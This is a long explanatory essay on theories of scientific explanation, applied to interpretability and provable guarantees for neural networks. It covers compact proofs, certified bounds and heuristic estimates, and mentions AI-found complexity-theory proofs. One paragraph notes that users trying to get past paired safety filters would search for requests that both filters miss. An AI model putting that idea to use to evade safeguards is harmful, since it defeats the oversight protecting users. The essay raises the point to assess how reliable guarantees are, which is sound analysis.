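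Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that the objection misreads van Fraassen, a point they credit to Alan Richardson. He had written that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first limits which factors can be relevant, and the questioner's interests then select among them. Astrology is not accepted science, so the right response to the Kennedy question is to reject it rather than grade answers to it. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, likewise argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

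Kitcher and Salmon had already argued that if van Fraassen adds constraints strong enough to exclude astrology, he has to admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe. He would not want to admit this, because he holds that pure science aims only to fit the observable facts. Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can find out what is objectively relevant only through the theories they accept. Suppose Jane explains a case of lung cancer by the patient's smoking. Dick can't reject her explanation on his tarot reader's word that smoking is irrelevant, but he could reject it if he justifiably held a rival scientific theory.

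The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that scientists sometimes agree that a theory is true but still argue about whether it explains something. The reply "use accepted science" doesn't help them settle that argument.

The philosopher Peter Railton offered a more objective constraint, which Salmon later took up. Railton imagined an ideal explanatory text containing everything that bears on why an event happened. An ordinary explanation is good to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about its contents. Our interests affect which part of the text we want to read, but not what the text says. Lloyd and Anderson think this adds nothing in practice, since people would still have to consult current science to guess at the text.

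They are probably right about procedure. But a repair that relies on a theory will fail if the theory is wrong about what the fault depends on, however many experts accept it. The mechanic needs to know what the fault really depends on, and accepted science is the best evidence of that.

Usefulness is not enough to make something an explanation, either. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), Salmon discusses a falling barometer, which is a good basis for predicting a storm but does not help explain it, because the barometer doesn't cause the storm. The barometer would pass Leake's checks for prediction. A sailor who only wants to know whether to leave port doesn't need an explanation.

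Nearly everyone accepts that purpose can determine which question an explanation answers. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that even James Woodward, who ties explanation to what we could manipulate, lets context determine only the contrast class. Much of the dispute is about whether purpose still matters once the question is complete. Vasilyeva and colleagues found that goals systematically shifted people's ratings of explanations even when the contrast was spelled out. They suggest that goals could therefore supply the limits on relevance that Kitcher and Salmon found missing, but they grant that a traditional account could accommodate the results if people were selecting different parts of one underlying explanation.

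### The used-car salesman

In the cases so far, purpose has only determined which true explanation to give. In Leake's example, bad management and excessive local taxes would each have been enough to bankrupt a company. A politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies can use the tax explanation, because the government controls taxes. A shareholder in a company in a low-tax state gains more from knowing about the management. Neither person's interests affect whether taxes or management could bankrupt a company. Lower taxes might save other companies, but the politician cannot conclude that they would have saved this one, because its managers would have bankrupted it anyway.

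A different claim is that a purpose can make a false explanation good. In Leake's example, from the film *Breaking Away*, a used-car salesman is taking a buyer for a test drive when the car dies and won't restart. He says the car hates expensive petrol and he must have put some in by mistake. He knows this is untrue, but it shifts the blame from the car to his mistake and suggests that the car is cheap to run. For Leake, the false explanation serves the salesman's purpose better than the truth would.

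The buyer's purpose differs from the salesman's. Harding and colleagues proposed measuring an explanation by how much it changes the expected reward of what the listener does. Suppose the salesman's story persuades the buyer, who would otherwise have walked away, to pay £1,200 for a car worth £400. The explanation scores −£800 if the formula uses the buyer's rewards and +£800 if it uses the salesman's. Usefulness alone gives no reason to prefer one score over the other. An obvious reason to prefer the buyer's is that the salesman presents his story as information for the buyer's decision, so it has to meet the buyer's purpose.

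Judging an explanation by its usefulness to the listener still doesn't rule out every falsehood. Suppose a mechanic who doesn't want to explain batteries again tells a driver that headlights overheat if left on in a parked car. The driver always switches them off after that, and the car starts every morning. For this one habit, the falsehood works as well as the truth. Then the driver leaves the interior light on over a two-week holiday, because it never gets hot, and comes home to a flat battery. People reuse explanations in situations nobody planned for, where false ones are much more likely to fail.

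A true explanation can still mislead the listener. Leake cites psychological research which found that people who want to excuse a poor performance blame outside influences. The manager who ordered layoffs, for example, can deflect blame by pointing to an outside consultant who did help shape the decision. One way to distinguish this from honest selection is to ask whether the speaker could tell the listener why they chose that cause. A mechanic can say that they mentioned the lights because the listener can do something about them, but the manager can hardly admit to mentioning the consultant to avoid blame.

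Even Leake's program, ACCEPTER, checked whether an explanation was plausible as well as useful. When a user proposed that Russia had sabotaged the Challenger launch, ACCEPTER flagged the explanation as implausible on the grounds that Russia would not risk such a dangerous confrontation with the United States. It rated Libya as a more reasonable suspect. Such a check helps assess whether an explanation is likely to be true, but it is only as good as the beliefs it relies on.

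### The case for standards that hold for every purpose

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from truth rather than usefulness. They write about mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through causal explanations of what happens inside them. Two research teams had explained how the same model performs an algorithmic task, and both explanations looked valid but described inconsistent mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that without shared criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or rely on personal preference.

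They collect criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Some are necessary. An explanation has to be falsifiable, so that a test could show it to be wrong, and causal-mechanistic, tracing a continuous chain of steps from cause to outcome. It must also be free of contradictions. Among explanations that qualify, they consider three virtues the most important:

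- Simplicity, which could mean positing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program. These measures can rank explanations differently.
- Fruitfulness, the probability the explanation gives to data that were not available when somebody proposed it.
- Being hard to vary, so that small changes to the explanation make it worse.

They illustrate the last with the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth is falsifiable, and Australia's summer during the Greek winter refutes it. But a storyteller could swap in another goddess with another sorrow without changing the predictions. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis allows no such substitution, and it correctly predicts opposite seasons in the two hemispheres.

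In their formal version, each explanation E has a score, and E is hard to vary if no small edit can raise that score (a local maximum):

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data it was built to fit and k(E) is its complexity. Suppose we measure both terms in bits, with log Acc(E) = −20 and k(E) = 50, so that hv(E) is −70. A patch that adds 10 bits of complexity and improves the fit by 5 lowers the score to −75, and we should leave it out. If the patch improved the fit by 15, the score would rise to −65, and the original was not hard to vary after all.

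The argument that these virtues lead to truth relies mostly on examples, and on a book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the details. The case is strongest for fruitfulness. Einstein's theory predicted how far starlight would bend near the sun before anyone had measured it, so nobody could have adjusted the theory to fit the result. Observers confirmed the prediction at the eclipse of 1919. For simplicity, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to conspiracy theories, which can account for many odd facts at once but need many extra assumptions to do so.

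Being hard to vary is weaker evidence for an explanation than it looks. A function can have several local maxima, so two incompatible explanations could both be hard to vary, and the definition alone would not settle the dispute between the two teams.

The framework treats usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness. Researchers test whether an explanation helps with some further task, such as making a model forget something. Success is evidence that the explanation is true only if a false one would probably have failed. Passing one practical test may not be enough, as with the mechanic's story about overheating headlights, which passed its first. In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow researchers with different use cases to weigh the virtues differently, but they say an explanation can hardly be good without the three main virtues.

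### Four kinds of explanation for AI

In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) doubts that one set of criteria can cover everything people ask of AI. Yao distinguishes four kinds of explanation, each with its own criteria, and treats none as primary. Diagnostic-explanations identify the mechanisms behind a particular output. Expectation-explanations describe what a model does in general. Explication-explanations make an output understandable to a person. Role-explanations justify using the model at all in a given social setting.

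Suppose a patient receives the wrong prescription. Knowing that the prescriber was a doctor is not enough to explain the error, which may lie in the doctor's judgement or in a faulty diagnostic tool. But the doctor's qualification is what matters if the question is whether this person was allowed to prescribe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework excludes answers of this second kind because it requires explanations to be about the network itself. That requirement is reasonable for their field but too narrow for a patient who wants to contest a decision.

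The two positions are closer on truth. Yao treats accuracy and understanding as separate criteria, because a simplified model can teach well without being accurate, though whether it gives real understanding is a further question. Still, an explication of a model's output has to match the mechanism that produced it, however clear and satisfying it is and whatever the listener wants it for.

Neither paper tests its proposal against outcomes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade four interpretability methods with their own rubric but don't check whether explanations with higher grades are more often true. Yao leaves measures for each of the four kinds to future work.

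### What the task can and cannot change

Consistency seems to be required whatever an explanation is for, because anything follows from a contradiction, and a forecast that could equally well have been its opposite helps no one. Falsifiability seems to be required for a similar reason, since an explanation that fits every possible outcome gives no one grounds for doing one thing rather than another. If we want an explanation and not just a warning sign, the thing being explained must also depend on whatever the explanation cites.

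The task determines how much error is acceptable in an explanation, but it doesn't change what is true. For example, the rule that a starter motor needs 20 ampere-hours in the battery uses a round number. A driver can tolerate an error of 5 either way, but a manufacturer predicting failures in cars with old batteries cannot. If the true figure is 40, the rule is wrong whatever the task.

The need for a causal mechanism seems to vary with the task more than Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow, since they treat it as necessary. The manufacturer can use a reliable rule about charge to predict which cars will fail, without tracing the current through the solenoid. Simplicity also varies, even on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which measures an explanation's length relative to a background theory. An explanation that mentions the solenoid is short for a mechanic but much longer for somebody who must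 first be told what a solenoid is. Which causes to mention, how much detail to give and whether to go beyond the model to the people using it also depend on the task.

Usefulness therefore doesn't make a false explanation correct, though a true explanation can still be unhelpful for a given purpose. Whether anyone needs to know a network's mechanism at all also depends on the purpose. But if two teams describe incompatible mechanisms in the same network, at least one description is wrong, and only further experiments can show which.

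## Explaining by derivation, to predict or guarantee

The manufacturer's forecast of which cars will fail is a derivation. Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful") treats this kind of argument as the standard form of scientific explanation. They set four conditions:

- The explanandum follows from the explanans by valid deduction.
- The explanans includes at least one general law, and the deduction fails without it.
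- The explanans has empirical content, which means that observation or experiment could in principle test it.
- The statements in the explanans are true.

An explanans that implies an observable event already has one testable consequence, so it meets the requirement of empirical content almost automatically. The requirement that the explanans be true is stricter. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence for it, but then the same explanation could be correct one year and incorrect the next as new evidence came in.

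### A copper rod

Suppose somebody warms a one-metre copper rod by 50 degrees Celsius. Copper lengthens by about 17 millionths of its length for each degree, so the rod lengthens by 1 m × 50 × 0.000017 = 0.00085 m, or 0.85 mm. The derivation needs that law about copper's expansion, because the rod's length and the temperature rise alone imply nothing about expansion. Anyone with a thermometer and a micrometer can test the result.

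The same calculation supports a guarantee. An engineer who leaves a 1 mm gap at the end of the rod can promise that the rod will not jam, and can promise the same for any shorter copper rod or smaller rise in temperature.

Hempel also used a copper rod in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, but his rod is under lengthwise stress while it heats up. One derivation starts from the law that copper lengthens when heated, and another from the law that it lengthens under stress. Hempel thought that either one explains why the rod got longer. To explain why it got longer by a particular amount, which is what the engineer needs, we need both causes and a quantitative law for their joint effect. If the stress alone adds 0.2 mm, the rod lengthens by 1.05 mm and jams. The heat calculation contained no mistake, but it relied on the unstated premise that nothing else was acting on the rod.

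Some explanations account for less than they seem to. Freud once wrote "Thursday, October 20th" among his notes for September. He explained the slip by his wish that a patient due on 20 October would come sooner, as he had few others. Even if we grant a law that slips of the pen express strong wishes, it implies only that Freud's slip would express this wish in some way, and many other slips would have done that. Hempel called this a partial explanation. He objected less to the explanation that butter melted because it was in a hot pan, which leaves out laws that anybody could supply.

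Not every true generalisation can serve as the law. Hempel contrasted the generalisation that gases expand when heated with the statement that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Even if true, the statement about the board doesn't explain why any member is bald or give a reason to expect the next recruit to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no account of the difference between laws and other true generalisations has won general acceptance, and that biology and economics rely on generalisations with known exceptions. A forecaster can tolerate rare exceptions, but guaranteeing a result requires knowing when they occur.

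### Explanation as prediction after the event

The calculation that predicts the rod's 0.85 mm expansion before anyone warms it also explains the expansion afterwards. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in whether we already know the outcome when we make the argument. This symmetry thesis holds both that any adequate explanation could have served to predict the event and that any prediction of this form could serve to explain it.

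A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, which counts against the claim that predictions explain. Untreated syphilis seems to explain why a man has paresis, but nobody could have predicted the paresis from the syphilis. This counts against the claim that explanations predict, though a defender of that claim can answer that syphilis explains only why he was at risk.

Many laws give only probabilities, and for these Hempel added the inductive-statistical model. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients with a streptococcus infection recover when they take penicillin, and that John Jones took it and recovered. His recovery doesn't follow by deduction, but the law makes it highly probable, and for Hempel that is enough to explain it. A recovery rate of 30 per cent would not have been enough. Further facts can also undermine this kind of support, though they can't undermine a valid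 deduction from true premises. If we learn that Jones has a strain that resists penicillin, for example, we can no longer use the 90 per cent figure to predict his recovery.

Wesley Salmon rejected Hempel's demand that an explanation show its outcome to be highly probable. He argued that if chance really decides between two outcomes, we understand the unlikely one as well as the likely one once we know every factor that affects the odds. He may be right about understanding, but Hempel's demand is better for someone who has to predict, since a 20 per cent chance of recovery doesn't justify predicting that a patient will recover.

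### Derivations that do not explain

The puzzle about the tower's shadow is also a counterexample to Hempel and Oppenheim's model. Suppose a flagpole 10 m tall stands on level ground with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the pole's shadow is 10 / tan 30° = 17.3 m long. The same law and angle give the height from the shadow: 17.3 × tan 30° = 10 m. Both calculations meet all four conditions, but only the first is an explanation. Sawing 2 m off the pole shortens the shadow to 13.9 m, but the pole stays the same height when the sun climbs and shortens the shadow. The four conditions don't require a derivation to run from cause to effect.

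Salmon's example of the birth control pills shows that the conditions also let in factors that make no difference to the outcome. He calls such irrelevancies "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". All men who take birth control pills regularly fail to get pregnant, John Jones is a man who takes them regularly, and so he fails to get pregnant. The argument is valid, its premises are true, and the conclusion doesn't follow without the generalisation, but the pills have nothing to do with why he doesn't get pregnant. A similar argument explains why some salt dissolved in water by saying that a witch had hexed it, since all hexed salt dissolves.

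Salmon first proposed removing irrelevant factors by comparing probabilities. A man's chance of pregnancy is zero with or without birth control pills, so this method leaves the pills out of the explanation, but it keeps them for women, whose chance does depend on them. The method doesn't settle the direction of causation, because the probabilities can show the same pattern when B causes both A and C as when A causes B and B causes C.

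The philosopher Michael Scriven challenged the model with an explanation that seems to need no law. "My knee hit the desk and knocked over the inkwell" explains the stain on the carpet, though few people could state a law about knees and inkwells. Hempel replied that anyone who uses the word "caused" in such an explanation tacitly claims that some law exists. Either way, the homeowner can deal with the stain without knowing the law, but a desk-maker who wants to promise that the inkwell will survive a knock needs to know how hard a knock it can take.

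These cases are a serious problem for anyone who hoped that deduction from laws would identify causes, but much less of a problem for anyone who uses derivation to predict. A surveyor who can't climb the flagpole is right to work out its height from the shadow, and an insurer can be certain that John Jones will never claim for maternity care. Some philosophers accept Hempel's idea that an explanation shows an event was to be expected, and look for a further ingredient that would supply direction and relevance, but a forecaster doesn't need that ingredient.

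This defence has two limits. First, a derivation stops being reliable when someone's action changes its premises, as would have happened if a hospital had used the pneumonia model for triage. Second, an irrelevant premise still has to be checked, and it limits whom the conclusion covers. An insurer who relies on the argument about pills has to check that Jones takes them and can't guarantee anything about men who don't. Once the insurer knows that the pills make no difference, it can drop that check and extend the guarantee to every man.

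### A proof for every input

The same saving is possible with neural networks. To guarantee something about a network is to derive from its weights a conclusion about a whole class of inputs, for instance that the network answers at least 95 per cent of them correctly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved statements like this about very small versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models. Each had about 8,300 weights and a single task, which was to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

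We can prove exactly how accurate such a network is by running it on all 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 = 16,777,216 possible sequences. A record of the runs is a valid proof, but it shows only which sequences the network gets right, not what those sequences have in common or how the network finds the answer. The method also quickly becomes impractical for longer sequences. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than a billion billion sequences. Gross and colleagues chose four because it was the longest length they could feasibly check this way.

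Their shorter proofs combine a program that takes the network's weights θ and returns a number C(θ) with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, C(θ) is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, and the number of arithmetic operations this takes measures the proof's length. A program that always returns zero would meet these requirements, but its guarantee would be empty, or "vacuous". The aim is a program that runs quickly and returns a number close to the true accuracy.

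To find one, the researchers first worked out the network's mechanism. Its attention layer, which computes how strongly each number in the sequence influences the output, gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention, on average, as a number one smaller. The network then copies the numbers into its output in proportion to the attention they received. In the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, each 49 gets about 0.29 times the attention of the 50, so the three together get 0.87 times as much. The 50 should therefore still have slightly more weight in the output than the 49s combined.

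This knowledge lets a proof skip most of the sequences. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference, so the program can assume the least favourable order and stop checking the others. Because the attention layer takes weighted averages, the program can also skip most mixtures of numbers. It only needs to check sequences that keep the largest and last numbers and fill the remaining places with copies of one other number. For example, if the network is right for both 12, 12, 50, 7 and 30, 30, 50, 7, it must also be right for 12, 30, 50, 7. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

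Gross and colleagues also built 100 "sub-cubic" proofs that avoid going through even that many cases. They use more of the mechanism, for instance by treating all numbers well below the largest as if they were the most troublesome of them. Here are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
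| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a better way of bounding sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of one minor component | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks perform equally well in every row. The guarantees differ because a short proof must rely on worst-case assumptions about whatever it doesn't compute. The cubic proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the full check, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The next reduction in arithmetic is much smaller but lowers the guarantee by 25 points.

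The better way of bounding sums shows how understanding can tighten a guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose the margin of the right answer is f + g, and both depend on whether the largest number is high or low. If it is low, f is 0 and g is between 9 and 11. If it is high, f is 10 and g is between −1 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 9. A proof that takes the worst cases of f and g separately gets a bound of 0 − 1 = −1, which doesn't guarantee a positive margin, because it combines f from the low case with g from the high case. A better proof first adds to f the average value of g in each case. That sum is 10 in both cases, and the rest of g is never below −1, so the bound is 9. To think of this split, someone has to know that g depends mostly on the largest number.

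### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation used as input to a proof cannot produce a false guarantee. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) make this a formal requirement in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their program takes the network's weights and a description of its mechanism, and must return a valid lower bound on accuracy even if the description is wrong, though a bad description makes the bound looser.

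They used this to examine a dispute of the kind that worried Ayonrinde and Jaburi. The networks had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Given any two of the 120 possible rearrangements, a network has to name the one that results from doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms for how networks do this. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed, and proposed a third account that includes parts of each.

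Their program builds an idealised network that follows the proposed account exactly. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the right answer's lead in the idealised network and the most the real network could depart from that ideal. If the lead is 5 points and the departure can't exceed 3, the real network must be right too. If the departure could be 6, the program counts the pair as a failure. Because the idealised network is highly symmetrical, one run gives its lead for all 14,400 pairs.

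With the new account, the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time a full check takes. With the older account the researchers tested in this way, it guaranteed nothing for any network. With the new account, it also guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks. The researchers inspected these and found that many did not fit the account. All of the networks were accurate, so testing their outputs would not have revealed the mismatch.

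The method gives stronger evidence for an explanation than against one. A tight bound from a short proof is hard to get by luck, but a bound of zero may only mean that nobody has found a good way to turn the explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues grant that the explanation that guaranteed nothing still describes something real about the networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other means, because the tightness of the bound reflects accuracy and the length of the proof reflects simplicity. Compact proofs have been less successful so far as a source of new explanations, and Gross and colleagues say that theirs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

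### How far the proofs have scaled

Small errors are the main obstacle in larger networks. An approximation that is slightly off in one layer feeds into the next, and if we don't know how the errors combine, a proof has to assume that they reinforce each other. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ K · εₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where K is the most that a layer can magnify an error and δₗ is the new error it adds. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 in each layer, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4.0 after four. The actual error may stay near 0.1 throughout. Gross and colleagues met this problem inside a single layer. They approximated four matrices separately, and the worst-case error for their product came out orders of magnitude larger than the real one.

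Another obstacle is that people had to write each proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this step, using a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The main experiments used a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The recipe gives a meaningful bound within a single layer of a common type, but the errors for the whole model are still too large to guarantee anything.

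The largest language model in this line of work seems to be TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces each block of the model with an extracted description and bounds the total error with a formula much like the one above. A computer has checked the general theorem behind the formula. But some of the numbers in the formula were measured on recorded inputs, and the limit on how much a block can magnify errors is partly assumed. *BlockCert* explicitly claims no guarantee for all possible inputs.

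Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, narrow the claim in another way. They certify statements about a transformer's attention, such as which items receive the most, for one input and all sufficiently small changes to it. This is useful to someone who worries that an observation was a fluke of one example, but it provides little information about inputs of a different kind.

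The size of network that researchers have managed to prove things about depends on what they set out to guarantee. They have proved accuracy over every input for networks with thousands of weights, and properties of a single layer for a model with tens of millions. At a billion weights, they have only a conditional bound. None of this comes near a guarantee that a commercial language model will never give a certain kind of answer. Such a guarantee would also be hard to state, because "never gives harmful advice" is not an exact specification in the way that "returns the largest of four numbers" is.

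It is hard to guarantee a network's behaviour just by testing it on more examples. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) proves that, for some functions, slightly enlarging a transformer design makes it exponentially harder to establish from examples alone that a network computes the right function. A few examples may be enough for the smaller design, but adding one attention head makes the required number vastly larger. The theorem concerns idealised transformers and worst cases, so ordinary testing can still be informative, but a guarantee will usually require examining the weights.

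### Settling for less than proof

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing their worst-case bounds with "typical-case heuristic guarantees", an idea they take from *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety and also funded Gross and colleagues' project. The centre uses the term "heuristic explanation" for a heuristic argument that accounts for a network's behaviour.

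The main principle is to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Suppose 100 small errors each push a result up or down by 1. A proof has to allow for a total error of 100, but if the errors are independent, the total is typically about 10. For a network with many layers, assuming independence could therefore give an informative estimate where a proof would give a bound too loose to be useful.

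But a heuristic explanation can be wrong even though nobody made a mistake. Suppose a filter for dangerous requests misses 1 in 100, and so does its backup. From those figures, we can prove only that at most 1 in 100 dangerous requests gets past both, since the filters might miss exactly the same ones. The presumption of independence gives 1 in 10,000. If an engineer then discovers that both filters fail on requests in the same rare language, the estimate has to rise, perhaps to 1 in 100. New information can undermine an inductive-statistical explanation in the same way, as when we learn that the patient's infection resists penicillin.

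Whether that is acceptable depends on what the estimate is for. It may work well for a company that wants to know how often its filters will fail in ordinary use, provided the company keeps looking for reasons to revise it. It is a poor basis for a promise about users who are trying to get past the filters, because they will search for the requests on which both filters fail.

### Certain before anyone grasps it

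A full proof can make a result certain long before people understand it. A mathematical theorem is not an event and its proof cites no laws of nature, so the proof doesn't meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions. But Hempel compared his models with the logician's definition of a proof, an ideal that written proofs rarely meet in full because mathematicians skip steps. Proofs checked by software such as Lean now come close to that ideal, because the software accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

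In late October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, together with a proof in Lean. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where the conditions have forms such as "x or y or not z". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, so a better algorithm can reduce the exponent only by a constant factor. For every c above zero, OpenAI's algorithm takes fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps once n is large enough.

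The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result two days after its release in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. He had not verified the proof, but he thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs that were simpler but did not give the best possible bounds, and Fortnow advised readers who wanted to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's. A month later, John D. Cook reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

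Anthropic had its own proof, which an internal model found on 16 October without human input and which Lean has also checked. The web page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". Mathematical papers don't usually state separately how much of a proof people understand, but doing so is sensible when a computer can verify a proof that nobody fully understands.

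Someone who knows only that the theorem is true can easily draw the wrong conclusions from it. The running time in OpenAI's paper is roughly 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n). With logarithms to base 2 and constants left out, that exponent equals n when n is 65,536, and falls to half of n only when n is 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number. The theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so it doesn't imply a faster program for any formula that people are likely to write down. Fortnow also explains that other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, are no easier than before, because translating them into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" have also lost their support, but the problems may still be hard. A computer scientist needs some understanding of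 the subject to see any of this, and the Lean certificate doesn't provide it.

Long before AI, people could be sure a proof was correct without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985, when he was a new graduate student, his adviser asked him to read a handwritten manuscript with an important new proof. He spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had none. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

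People supplied the missing understanding of the AI proof before publication, when Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams rewrote it. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), another post on Computational Complexity, defines the two problems the proof concerns. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as 7, −3 and −4 do. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and most experts believed that no method could lower either exponent. The post includes a draft from two years earlier that gives the main reason for this belief, which is that many people had tried and failed. It adds that this is not mathematical evidence.

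Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lower the exponent for 3SUM to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves about one per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so it has no practical value. The result matters because it shows that the old barrier does not exist. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and the two researchers state on their first page that they did not come up with it. The original proof built from scratch things that could have been cited, used unnecessary algebra, and would have been unreadable to a non-expert. The researchers cut the detours, explained how the proof relates to earlier work, and replaced an algorithm that relied on random choices with one that doesn't.

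Vassilevska Williams recognised the central idea. She had suggested the same approach to her students years before, and one of them had written up some attempts in notes from 2023. The approach had failed in every case she and the student tried, so the notes contained no proven result. She gave the notes to two publicly available Claude models, along with a 1982 paper that contained the missing ingredient. Each model was run once and found the key steps of the result in about an hour. Without the notes, each model failed in all three runs, and in one of those runs it concluded that the approach probably would not work.

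## Explaining by mechanism, to repair or control

To fix a network's errors, an engineer has to know what to change and what else the change will affect. A correct account of the mechanism can provide both, but a proof that the network gets at least 95 per cent of its inputs right doesn't show how to fix the rest.

### What counts as a mechanism

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In a car's starter circuit, the entities include the battery, the solenoid and the motor, and the activities include supplying current, pulling contacts together and turning the engine. The process starts when the driver turns the key and finishes when the engine fires. The organisation matters as much as the parts. If someone wired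 the motor straight to the key switch, all the parts would still be there, but the motor's current would soon burn out the switch.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function. This definition doesn't require a start or a finish, so it fits cycles better, such as a battery starting an engine that then recharges the battery. They also point out that biologists work out a mechanism in particular examples and then investigate how far other cases resemble them. A derivation covers every case that meets its conditions, but a mechanic who knows one make of car has to check whether the next has the same layout. Researchers who have explained one neural network likewise have to check whether the next one works the same way.

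### Finding causes by intervening

According to James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least in some background conditions. One intervention that has no effect therefore doesn't rule X out as a cause. If the headlights had drawn 9 amperes for five hours instead of 10, the battery would have had 15 ampere-hours left, and the car still wouldn't have started. At 7 amperes, it would have had 25 left, and the car would have started.

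An intervention, in Woodward's sense, is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Suppose a mechanic fits a new battery and cleans the corroded clamps in the same job, and the car starts. The mechanic still doesn't know whether the old battery was at fault, because cleaning the clamps alone could have fixed the problem.

The intervention test captures the direction and relevance that Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions leave out. Pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm, and taking away John Jones's birth control pills doesn't make him pregnant. Some philosophers object that "intervention" is already a causal notion, so the test can't define causation in other terms. Woodward accepts this, but a mechanic can still use the test, because he knows how to change a battery and wants to know what will happen if he does.

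Woodward also allows interventions that nobody could carry out, so the moon's gravity can be a cause of the tides. But a repairer needs a cause they can act on, as Leake's checks required.

In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver (2007) uses interventions to decide which parts belong to a mechanism. Under his test of mutual manipulability, a part belongs if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes what the part does. The solenoid passes because disconnecting it stops the engine from turning, and turning the key makes it pull its contacts together. The dashboard lights dim whenever the starter turns, but removing their bulbs doesn't affect the engine, so they fail the first half. The insulation on the battery cable fails the second half. Stripping it can cause a short circuit that stops the car from starting, but turning the key doesn't change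 what the insulation does.

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness*, objected that nobody can change the behaviour of a whole without changing its parts, since the behaviour consists of what the parts do. The second half of the test therefore can't use interventions in Woodward's strict sense. This is a problem for defining parthood, but repair mostly depends on the first half of the test. A mechanic has to check for frayed insulation whether or not it counts as part of the mechanism.

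### What a mechanism adds for repair and control

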